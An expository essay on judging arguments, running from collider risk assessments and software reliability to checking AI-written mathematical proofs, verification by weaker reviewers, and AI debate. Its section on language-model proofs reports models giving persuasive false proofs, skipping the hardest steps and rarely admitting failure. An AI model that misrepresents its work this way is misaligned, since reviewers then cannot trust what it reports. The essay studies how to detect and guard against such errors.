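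The physicist Adrian Kent objected that the limit wasn't low enough anyway. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent calculated that the risk would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, even if one gave no weight to future generations. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the panel that reviewed the collider's safety withdrew its reassuring descriptions of its risk limits after Kent criticised them.

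In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out another gap. People could not have observed the Earth's destruction, so they would find the planet intact whether such disasters were common or rare, which is an observer-selection effect. The effect doesn't greatly weaken the evidence from other planets and old stars, since most of them could have been destroyed without killing us. But it matters a great deal for a third feared disaster, vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody could see such a bubble coming, so every observer would see an intact universe.

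Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a fix for this argument. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble of decayed vacuum reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such natural catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven panel had suggested that natural collisions would trigger them at least a thousand times more often than a collider would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the collider's risk at less than 10⁻¹² per year.

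Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* calls the reasoning about the Earth's age a "fundamental error". If planets face a constant risk after they form, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive long enough for observers to evolve, so its date of formation is no evidence about the risk. This objection seems weaker for vacuum decay, because a bubble could destroy a region before its planets formed. Kent also noted that, on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. Physicists had found a flaw in the original argument, another in its official defence, and at least one doubtful premise in the repair. None of these discoveries was evidence that the collider was dangerous.

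### Three arguments for the Large Hadron Collider

A different worry was that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, could create microscopic black holes, as some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's programme. But black holes made by cosmic rays would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, whereas the collider's might stay. To cover this case, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, give three arguments, and each of the last two assumes that the one before it fails.

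1. Microscopic black holes evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation. Nearly all physicists accept this, but nobody has observed it.
2. If they don't evaporate, they probably keep the electric charge of the particles that formed them. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have slowed down and stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which both still exist.
3. If they are somehow both stable and neutral, their growth depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions start to affect gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow significantly. Above that, it could grow faster, but then cosmic rays would also have created black holes that destroyed dense stars known to have lasted a billion years or more.

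Ord and colleagues praise this structure. If the first argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the second has the same chance whether or not the first has failed, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With a third argument like them, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion.

The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If a mistake in the first argument gives the second a 50% chance of failing too, the chance that both fail is one in two thousand, so adding the second argument only halves the risk. If there is a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake that would undermine every argument, no number of extra arguments can bring the chance of total failure below that. Failures in programs written by separate teams are also not independent when some inputs are hard for all of them.

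Some links between the three black hole arguments make them less likely to fail together than if they were independent, and others make them more likely to. Ellis and colleagues note that a black hole would lose its charge by a process that depends on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. So if the first argument fails because those principles are wrong, black holes are more likely to keep their charge, which the second argument needs. But the second and third arguments both rely on estimates of how many cosmic rays hit stars and planets. The same two people also worked out all three arguments, and one of them, Mangano, co-wrote the official review.

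That review concluded that such black holes "present no conceivable danger". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the review had changed the grounds for this confidence, relying mainly on cosmic rays, whereas CERN's previous safety report, in 2003, had relied on evaporation. In a talk described by *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure can only be an estimate of P(X|A), since nobody can be nearly that sure of having made no mistake.

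### What happens if the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues then asked whether the safety report was enough to justify running the collider. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume this without a substantial argument, and called for more work.

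The weakest part of their case is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and they admit that people have very little idea what it should be. Someone who would have given the collider a 1% chance of destroying the Earth before seeing any safety argument gets 6,500 expected deaths from the possibility of a flaw. Someone who would have said one in a million gets 0.65. There is reason to prefer a low estimate. The black hole disaster requires extra dimensions at the right scale, a collider that creates black holes, and black holes that are stable, neutral and quick to grow. A flaw in the three safety arguments would remove the reassurance about the last three conditions, but the first two would be as doubtful as before.

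Critics worry that this way of thinking forbids everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil couldn't plausibly do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, that a large enough imagined disaster could rule out almost any action. It accepts that experts' probabilities are often imprecise and disputed, but argues that people who must choose have nothing better to work with.

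The reply works for pencils, but it helps less when someone has described even a speculative mechanism. The risks then no longer obviously cancel, and people have to judge how plausible the mechanism is. They can't get that judgment from the formula, but using it does keep them from treating one in a billion as the answer just because a calculation produced it.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety studies at face value. The risk in the original example is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the published figure.

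### The feeling of understanding

People who rely on an argument have to judge whether they understand it, and people tend to overestimate their understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002, using a method that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found this "illusion of explanatory depth" in experts as well as novices.

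*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one cause is people mistaking knowledge of what a device does for knowledge of how it works. Someone who can use a zip can easily feel that they could explain how it works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that another cause is that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily find with a search engine or by asking an AI system.

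The experiments were about household objects, so they can't give an error rate for scientific arguments. But they suggest that a reader who feels sure of an argument should write out its steps from memory before relying on that feeling. Feeling unsure of an argument isn't reliable evidence against it either. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

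### Proofs that language models write

Careless writing used to be a useful warning that an argument might be careless too. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. Models also seldom say when they can't solve a problem. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions to mathematical problems and found only 114 in which the model said so. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers asked models to prove false theorems. The best model tested produced a "proof" about 29% of the time.

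Newer systems can do much harder mathematics, but experts still find persuasive errors. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), at least two specialists graded each of 39 AI solutions to ten research problems. They considered some essentially publishable. A common fault in the others was to prove the routine parts in great detail and skip the hardest step, sometimes by citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. A reader who spot-checked only the easy parts would have been too confident in the proof.

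Automatic graders miss some of these errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point above experts' scores and 12.2% more than a point below. It made the most errors on solutions that o3 had written, as one would expect if a model has the same blind spots when grading as when writing proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human graders gave zero to "proofs" of one false algebra statement, while model graders gave them credit. On another flawed problem, model graders took marks off solutions that correctly pointed out the flaw.

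When a model flags an error, it is often right. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. But that figure only measures false alarms. Someone deciding whether to trust a proof that has passed needs to know how many wrong proofs pass.

Readers also need to know how often the author is wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's proofs are correct, about 9.5% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the model attempts much harder problems and only a tenth of its proofs are correct, nearly half of the accepted ones are wrong, even though the grader is just as accurate and the accepted proofs may look just as convincing.

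OpenAI's recent mathematical work illustrates how much the error rate depends on which proofs are examined. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that the company announced in August 2026. It found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result, though the assessments varied in depth and some only partly checked certain dependencies.

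In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with formal proofs in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

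Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. All three withdrawals came from a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others that depended on it. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of about 0.4%, but like a retraction rate, it includes only errors that somebody has noticed, and hardly anyone had had time to read the manuscripts.

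## Which tests are still needed once an argument is accepted?

A reader who accepts an argument should still allow for the chance that it is wrong, and tests can reduce that chance. Working out by how much requires a common scale for arguments and test results, which Bertolino and Strigini (1998) provided for software in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*.

At the time, some engineers judged critical software by how often it failed in realistic tests, while most of industry relied on inspections and proofs meant to show that it had no faults. Bertolino and Strigini expressed that second aim as a probability of perfection, the probability that a system contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. Shutdown software that prints the wrong date on its reports can still be perfect if it always shuts down the reactor when it should. A valid proof doesn't guarantee perfection,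 because the specification may leave out something people need.

A safety assessor usually wants to know the chance that a system will get through its whole working life without failing. If it has a fixed failure rate, its chance of surviving T uses shrinks towards zero as T grows, just as its chance of passing T tests does. Now let P be the probability of perfection. A perfect system always survives, so

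chance of surviving T uses = P + (1 − P) × (chance that a faulty system survives T uses).

The part after the plus sign is never negative, so the total is at least P, however large T is.

Bertolino and Strigini calculated the chance of survival for three systems with fixed failure rates:

| System | Uses in its lifetime | Fails once in 1,000 uses | Once in 10 million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
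| Reactor protection | 60 | 94% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Critical equipment on an airliner | 3.6 million | About 0 | 69.8% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a car | 3 billion | About 0 | About 0 | 5% |

The airliner figures assume 400 aircraft of one type, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years. American regulators required that catastrophic equipment failures be "not anticipated to occur" in the life of all aircraft of a type. If that means a chance below 10%, a probability of perfection above 90% would be enough. Engineers relying on tests would need about 46 million flights without a failure to establish a failure rate of one in ten million flights, and even that rate would leave a 30% chance of a failure over the fleet's life.

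Bertolino and Strigini thought claims of 90% plausible in only a few cases, such as when the program does something very simple, like comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, or when the claim concerns one kind of failure that a formal proof rules out.

### How clean tests change the probability

Suppose an argument gives 90% confidence that a system is perfect, and that if it is faulty, it fails once in 10,000 uses on average. A perfect system passes every test, while the faulty one passes n tests in a row with probability 0.9999ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after n clean tests is

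0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ).

This comes to about 96% after 10,000 clean tests and about 99.9% after 50,000.

If the fault would instead cause a failure only once in a billion uses, a faulty system would be almost as likely as a perfect one to pass 50,000 tests, so passing them would raise confidence only from 90% to 90.0005%. This hardly matters for the airliner, because such a fault has about a 0.4% chance of causing a failure in 3.6 million flights. A fault that causes a failure once in a million flights is much worse. It has a 95% chance of going undetected in 50,000 tests and a 97% chance of causing at least one failure during the life of the fleet. Even if the system passed all 50,000 tests, the overall chance of a failure during that time would still be about 9%.

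Engineers rarely know how often a fault would cause failures, if there is one. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) therefore assume the failure rate that gives the system the lowest chance of surviving future use. This rate is neither very high nor very low, because tests would probably have exposed a fault that often causes failures, and a fault that almost never does would probably not matter. With 90% initial confidence that there is no fault, 10,000 clean tests and 10,000 future uses, the worst rate is about one failure in 14,000 uses, and the system has at least a 97% chance of completing the future uses without failure. That guaranteed chance falls back towards 90% if future uses greatly outnumber the tests.

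Strigini and Povyakalo warn that an assumption can look pessimistic and still give too much weight to successful tests. For example, an assessor who is 90% confident that a system is perfect might assume that, if it is faulty, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This looks pessimistic because the average failure rate is 50%. But systems that fail that often usually do so within a few tests, so under this assumption 99 tests without a failure would raise the assessor's confidence in perfection to 99.9%.

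A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. If the assessor then assumes the worst about the failure rate, nothing remains of the original claim. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is appropriate. When a product fails after being reputed to have no design faults, its makers usually withdraw and repair it, and the repaired version is a new product that needs a new argument.

Researchers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, used it to examine an informal habit of assessors. Someone who was 99% confident that a system failed less than once in 100,000 uses might claim only one in 1,000, and treat that figure as certain because it seemed so cautious. But the other 1% might belong to a system that fails every time. In the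 worst case the chance of failure is therefore 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%, ten times the supposedly cautious figure. (Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed safety studies weighs the two possibilities in the same way.)

Assuming the worst can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 clean tests are enough. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that opinion gave to three ranges of failure rate, and looked for the least favourable opinion that agreed with them. The number of tests rose to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where they divided the ranges. These calculations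 assume that test results are independent, and they report that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

### A backup that may be perfect

Engineers can also pair a complicated system, which they expect to fail occasionally, with a simple one that may be perfect. The Sizewell B reactor has main protection software of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired backup, and either can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the chance of both systems failing on a given demand is at most a × b, where a is the probability that the main system fails on that demand and b is the probability that the backup is imperfect. This limit holds even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.

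Engineers can't normally multiply failure probabilities like this, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. But whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A failure of the main system may mean that the demand was hard, but a perfect backup handles hard demands too, and the calculation already assumes that an imperfect one fails.

The assessor's doubts about the two systems can still be connected. For example, if the main system fails a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what both systems had to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults that would affect both, which gives a bound of roughly C + a × b. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for a and one in 100 for b, so the bound is about two in 100,000. If engineers improved both systems until a and b were each one in 10,000,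 the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be slightly above one in 100,000. Checking the requirements and sensors that the systems share would then help more than improving either system further.

Assessors at Sizewell B had relied on the backup in a similar way, though less formally. Bishop and colleagues report that the main software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but that the limit was relaxed to once in 1,000 after experts could not agree that the evidence supported the stricter figure.

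### Applications to learned systems

Hardly anyone would give a large neural network a 90% chance of being perfect, so an argument about one usually has to support a low failure rate instead. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. Road testing alone would require infeasible distances to show that accidents are rare enough, but less driving is needed if the design already gives strong reasons to expect safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that relatively high confidence beforehand could make the distance feasible. The reduced testing is only as trustworthy as the reasons for that confidence, which is a serious limitation when nobody can explain how the car's networks work.

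Range proofs about a network might supply some of those reasons. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposed combining verification results with data from use and then making the worst-case prediction. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) turns this into a calculation for classifiers, using evidence about how well they withstand small changes to their inputs and about which inputs they will meet. For example, if 2% of real inputs fall in one region and the classifier gets 5% of those wrong, the region adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A range proof might show that the classifier makes no errors in that region, but someone would still have to measure how often inputs fall in the regions without a proof.

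### What the remaining tests are for

However good the argument is, someone should run the complete system at least once under realistic conditions. A 99% probability that the system is perfect doesn't indicate how badly it would behave if it isn't. Bertolino and Strigini's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 after reasoning that one value would always fit in 16 bits. On Ariane 5's faster trajectory the value was too large, and the first rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. One realistic simulation of the flight would have exposed the defect.

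The first Space Shuttle software had a bug with a more than one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. A single trial would probably have missed it, but 459 trials would have had at least a 99% chance of catching it.

Other tests should focus on the argument's premises. Listing the premises helps testers choose inputs that random testing would almost never produce. For example, a search near the end of an enormous list would have exposed the overflow in binary search, while millions of searches on short lists would not.

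*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) divides the work between proof and testing for systems that include a learned detector. Testers measure how often the detector succeeds in each of several situations, and calculate a range that should contain the true success rate for each one. The proof then shows that the whole system is at least as safe as estimated, provided that every range does contain the true rate. With 100 situations, keeping the chance of any wrong range below 5% means that each range must have a 99.95% probability of being right. Testing the detector this way is much easier than observing enough accidents to estimate their frequency, because a detector's ordinary mistakes are common enough to count. But the test images still have to resemble those the detector will process in use.

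Someone must also confirm that the system in use is the one the argument covers. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the 5,000 simulated demands at Sizewell B were run on the final version of the protection software. British nuclear guidance also calls for a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished product.

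Checking that the installed system is the one the argument covers is harder when the system changes often. Zhao and colleagues analysed 51 months of records from Waymo's self-driving cars, during which the company was updating its software. For a trained network, an engineer can compare a digital fingerprint of the installed weights with that of the weights in the proof. Even if they match, the hardware may still round numbers differently from the way the proof assumes, so the engineer should also run a sample of inputs on both systems and compare the outputs.

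Arguments about rare events often have consequences for common ones, which people can check easily. Suppose researchers use a network's weights to estimate that it produces one word once in a billion outputs and another once in a hundred. The first word is too rare to count, but the second should appear about 100 times in 10,000 outputs. If it appears 200 times, something is wrong with the method. If it appears 103 times, that supports the method somewhat, though it may still fail for rare words.

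An argument about a company's software development process can also have observable consequences. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that developers of safety-critical software do not expect the final analyses to find any faults. If an analysis does find one, repairing it is not enough, because the discovery casts serious doubt on the process that was supposed to prevent it.

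### Monitoring while the system is in use

A premise may be true during testing and become false later, so some checks have to continue while the system is in use. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a simple monitor that checks the claims and assumptions in the safety case, the written argument that the system is acceptably safe. They prefer this to monitoring each component's detailed requirements, because critical software usually meets those requirements and the mistake is often in the requirements themselves.

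In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used whichever seemed to be working better, but that one could not send its commands. An independent device detected low fuel, but the warning system was designed to discard its signal unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. It could have raised the alarm much earlier, and the crew could have dealt with a false alarm with little trouble.

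A monitor also depends on premises. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor's alarm led to an automatic reset that blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to regain control. The monitor had worked as designed, so a higher probability of perfection would not have helped.

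For learned systems, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes monitors that check a system's behaviour in use against safety properties, and guardrails that check its inputs or outputs. Some premises are easy to monitor. For the chatbot classifier in the verification competition, a program could check whether each new sentence falls inside the box that the proof covers, and send the others to a person. Detecting that a self-driving car had met conditions unlike those in its tests would be much harder, because nobody can write down all the relevant differences.

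### Where the probability of perfection comes from

A sceptic can object that all these calculations start from a guess, and Strigini and Povyakalo concede that experts are poorly placed to make it. Weather forecasters and bookmakers learn to estimate probabilities well because they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right. But a specialist in critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

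Bertolino and Strigini reply that people can estimate the probability from records, such as how many similar programs from the same company turned out to have no faults, or how often similar proofs about similar problems missed a fault. The argument would still rest on a track record, in this case of how often such arguments have been right. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development records, if all eight earlier programs were perfect, the next one would have a 90% chance of being perfect. By comparison, someone with no initial opinion of the airliner's equipment would need to see about 32 million clean flights before giving it a 90% chance of surviving 3.6 million more.

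This is a good reply in principle, but nobody can observe that the eight earlier programs were perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating a product as nearly perfect if it has passed stringent checks and run for a long time without failing. That requires much of the testing that the argument seemed to make unnecessary, though customers may already have done it by using the older products. The new program must also resemble the old ones. In 1998 Bertolino and Strigini complained that people were not collecting the necessary statistics, and in 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo found that such evidence was still not widely available.

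The few published counts also allow different estimates. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the proved protocols of three distributed systems, so the same rule gives a newly proved protocol an 80% chance of being perfect. But at least two of the complete systems had serious faults in the unproved code around the protocols. At most one of the three complete systems was therefore perfect, so the rule gives a new system of this kind a chance of 40% or less. Three systems are far too few to give either figure much weight, but a customer who will run the complete system should start from the lower one.

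## How can a weaker reviewer check a stronger reasoner's argument?

A customer who estimates a new program's chance of being perfect needs to know how similar programs turned out. Reviewers can sometimes do without such records, because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Computer scientists call the party that offers an argument the prover, and the party that decides whether to accept it the verifier. The prover is often much stronger, with a faster computer, more knowledge or more time.

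### Checks that need no trust in the prover

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described such a check for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose a reviewer has two grids, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and an untrusted supplier provides a third grid, C, claiming it is their product. Computing the product by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the reviewer tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. This takes about three million multiplications.

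The two results always match if C is correct, and match at most half the time if it is wrong. A wrong C has at least one wrong entry, say in column j. In that entry's row, the two results differ by the sum of the row's errors in the columns where r has a one. Whatever the other coin tosses were, switching the j-th entry of r between 0 and 1 changes this sum by the error in the wrong entry of C, which isn't zero. So the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values, and the coin toss gives that value half the time.

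For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the supplier's C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), so the reviewer misses the error. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), so the reviewer catches it.

Each round uses fresh coin tosses, so a wrong product passes 20 rounds with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For the large grids, 20 rounds take only about 6% as many multiplications as the full calculation. The guarantee comes from the reviewer's random tosses, so it holds whatever the supplier's motives or record. But the supplier must not learn the tosses before choosing C, because it could then arrange errors that cancel out.

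Checking a formal proof is also far easier than finding one. In 1997 George Necula used this difference to let a computer safely run programs from strangers, in a scheme he called proof-carrying code:

1. The computer that will run the program, the host, has a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may not read memory outside their own area.
2. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
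3. The host scans the program and works out a logical statement that guarantees its safety if true.
4. The host checks that the supplier's proof really proves that statement, then runs the program.

If someone alters the program on the way, the host works out a different statement, and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still works, the altered program is safe too. The host doesn't need to know who wrote the program, but it relies on its own checker, the software that works out the statement, and the policy. A program can follow the rule about memory and still give wrong answers.

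### Tymoczko and Burge on computer proofs

Philosophers have disagreed about what people know when a computer has done the checking. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof required a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which took more than a thousand hours. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed the nature of mathematical proof. Until then, he said, mathematicians had known a theorem because someone could read and check the whole proof, but nobody could do that here. They believed the computer's part of the proof because a well-designed machine had completed it successfully, which Tymoczko compared to experimental evidence. In his view, anyone who accepts the theorem accepts that some mathematical knowledge rests on experience.

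Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that experience plays a smaller part. People use their eyes to read a colleague's proof and their memory to follow a long proof of their own, but this does not make the theorem an empirical claim. According to Burge, people are entitled to accept an intelligible message from what seems to be a rational source unless they have a reason for doubt, and they use perception only to receive the message. A computer can be such a source, so someone who relies on one can still know the theorem a priori, meaning that the justification does not come from experience.

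Burge's reply is plausible as an account of what sort of knowledge this is, but it gives little help to a reviewer who already has reasons for doubt, such as language models' persuasive false proofs. With a proof checker, the reviewer can rely on a small program instead of the model, though confidence in that program depends partly on experience, as Tymoczko said. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem that a general-purpose checker could verify. Mathematicians still had to trust the checker, but they no longer had to trust programs written for this one theorem.

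### What Lean settles about AI-written mathematics

Proof checkers now have far more to check. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

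Fewer than half of the main results have a formal proof. For those that do, Lean determines whether the formal conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so reviewers check that the proof contains none. Quartz (2026) reported none for the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Reviewers should also have Lean list the axioms that a proof uses, because an author could add the hardest step as an axiom instead of proving it.

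Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the theorem people care about. Suppose a formal theorem about fluids begins "for every flow with the following properties", and two of the properties contradict each other. No such flow exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about it. Familiar symbols may also be defined in unexpected ways. In Lean's standard library, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 3 − 5 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. As with a software specification, someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, definition by definition. This usually takes much less time than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the field.

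OpenAI published its most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with both a written proof and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem probably holds, but mathematicians studying the written proof are reading an argument that no machine has checked.

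On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve certain yes-or-no puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. The company published the text and a Lean version, and according to Inc. Russia, three specialists agreed to lead the checking. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they are well placed to notice if the formal statement differs from what they meant. Outsiders cannot check another result, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

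Outside mathematicians have found errors but have publicly settled very little else so far. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the best-known claims in the release include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, and nobody outside had confirmed them at the time. Infobae's account from late November covers errors and complaints, but no independent confirmation of any particular result.

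Checking these arguments is difficult partly because many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, a mathematician at Monash University writes that a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. An unreadable proof may still be correct, but only a machine can check it, and most of these results have no Lean version. OpenAI itself wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review".

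Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would help reviewers estimate how often the model is wrong. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power, but not the prompts or the model's name.

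### Interactive proofs and debate

In an interactive proof, unlike in Freivalds' check, the verifier asks the prover questions that only someone with the claimed knowledge could keep answering correctly. For example, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, her friend can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore give her excellent evidence that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

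Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that this method lets a verifier with limited time check the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. But the verifier needs the question in exact mathematical form, and nobody knows how to put "is this advice sound?" in that form.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that uses human judgment in place of the exact question. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The three researchers hoped that training the systems to win would produce honest answers, because they assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

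For example, the judge can settle a dispute over a long calculation with little work. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a 1,024-step calculation and Bob says she is wrong.

1. Alice states the value that the calculation has reached after step 512.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
3. Alice states the value at the middle of that half, and Bob again chooses a half.
4. After ten rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

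If Alice's result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob can always choose that half if he knows the correct values. If her result is right and she states the true values, Bob can only lead the judge to a correct step. Either way, the judge checks one step. A calculation with a million steps would need only ten more rounds.

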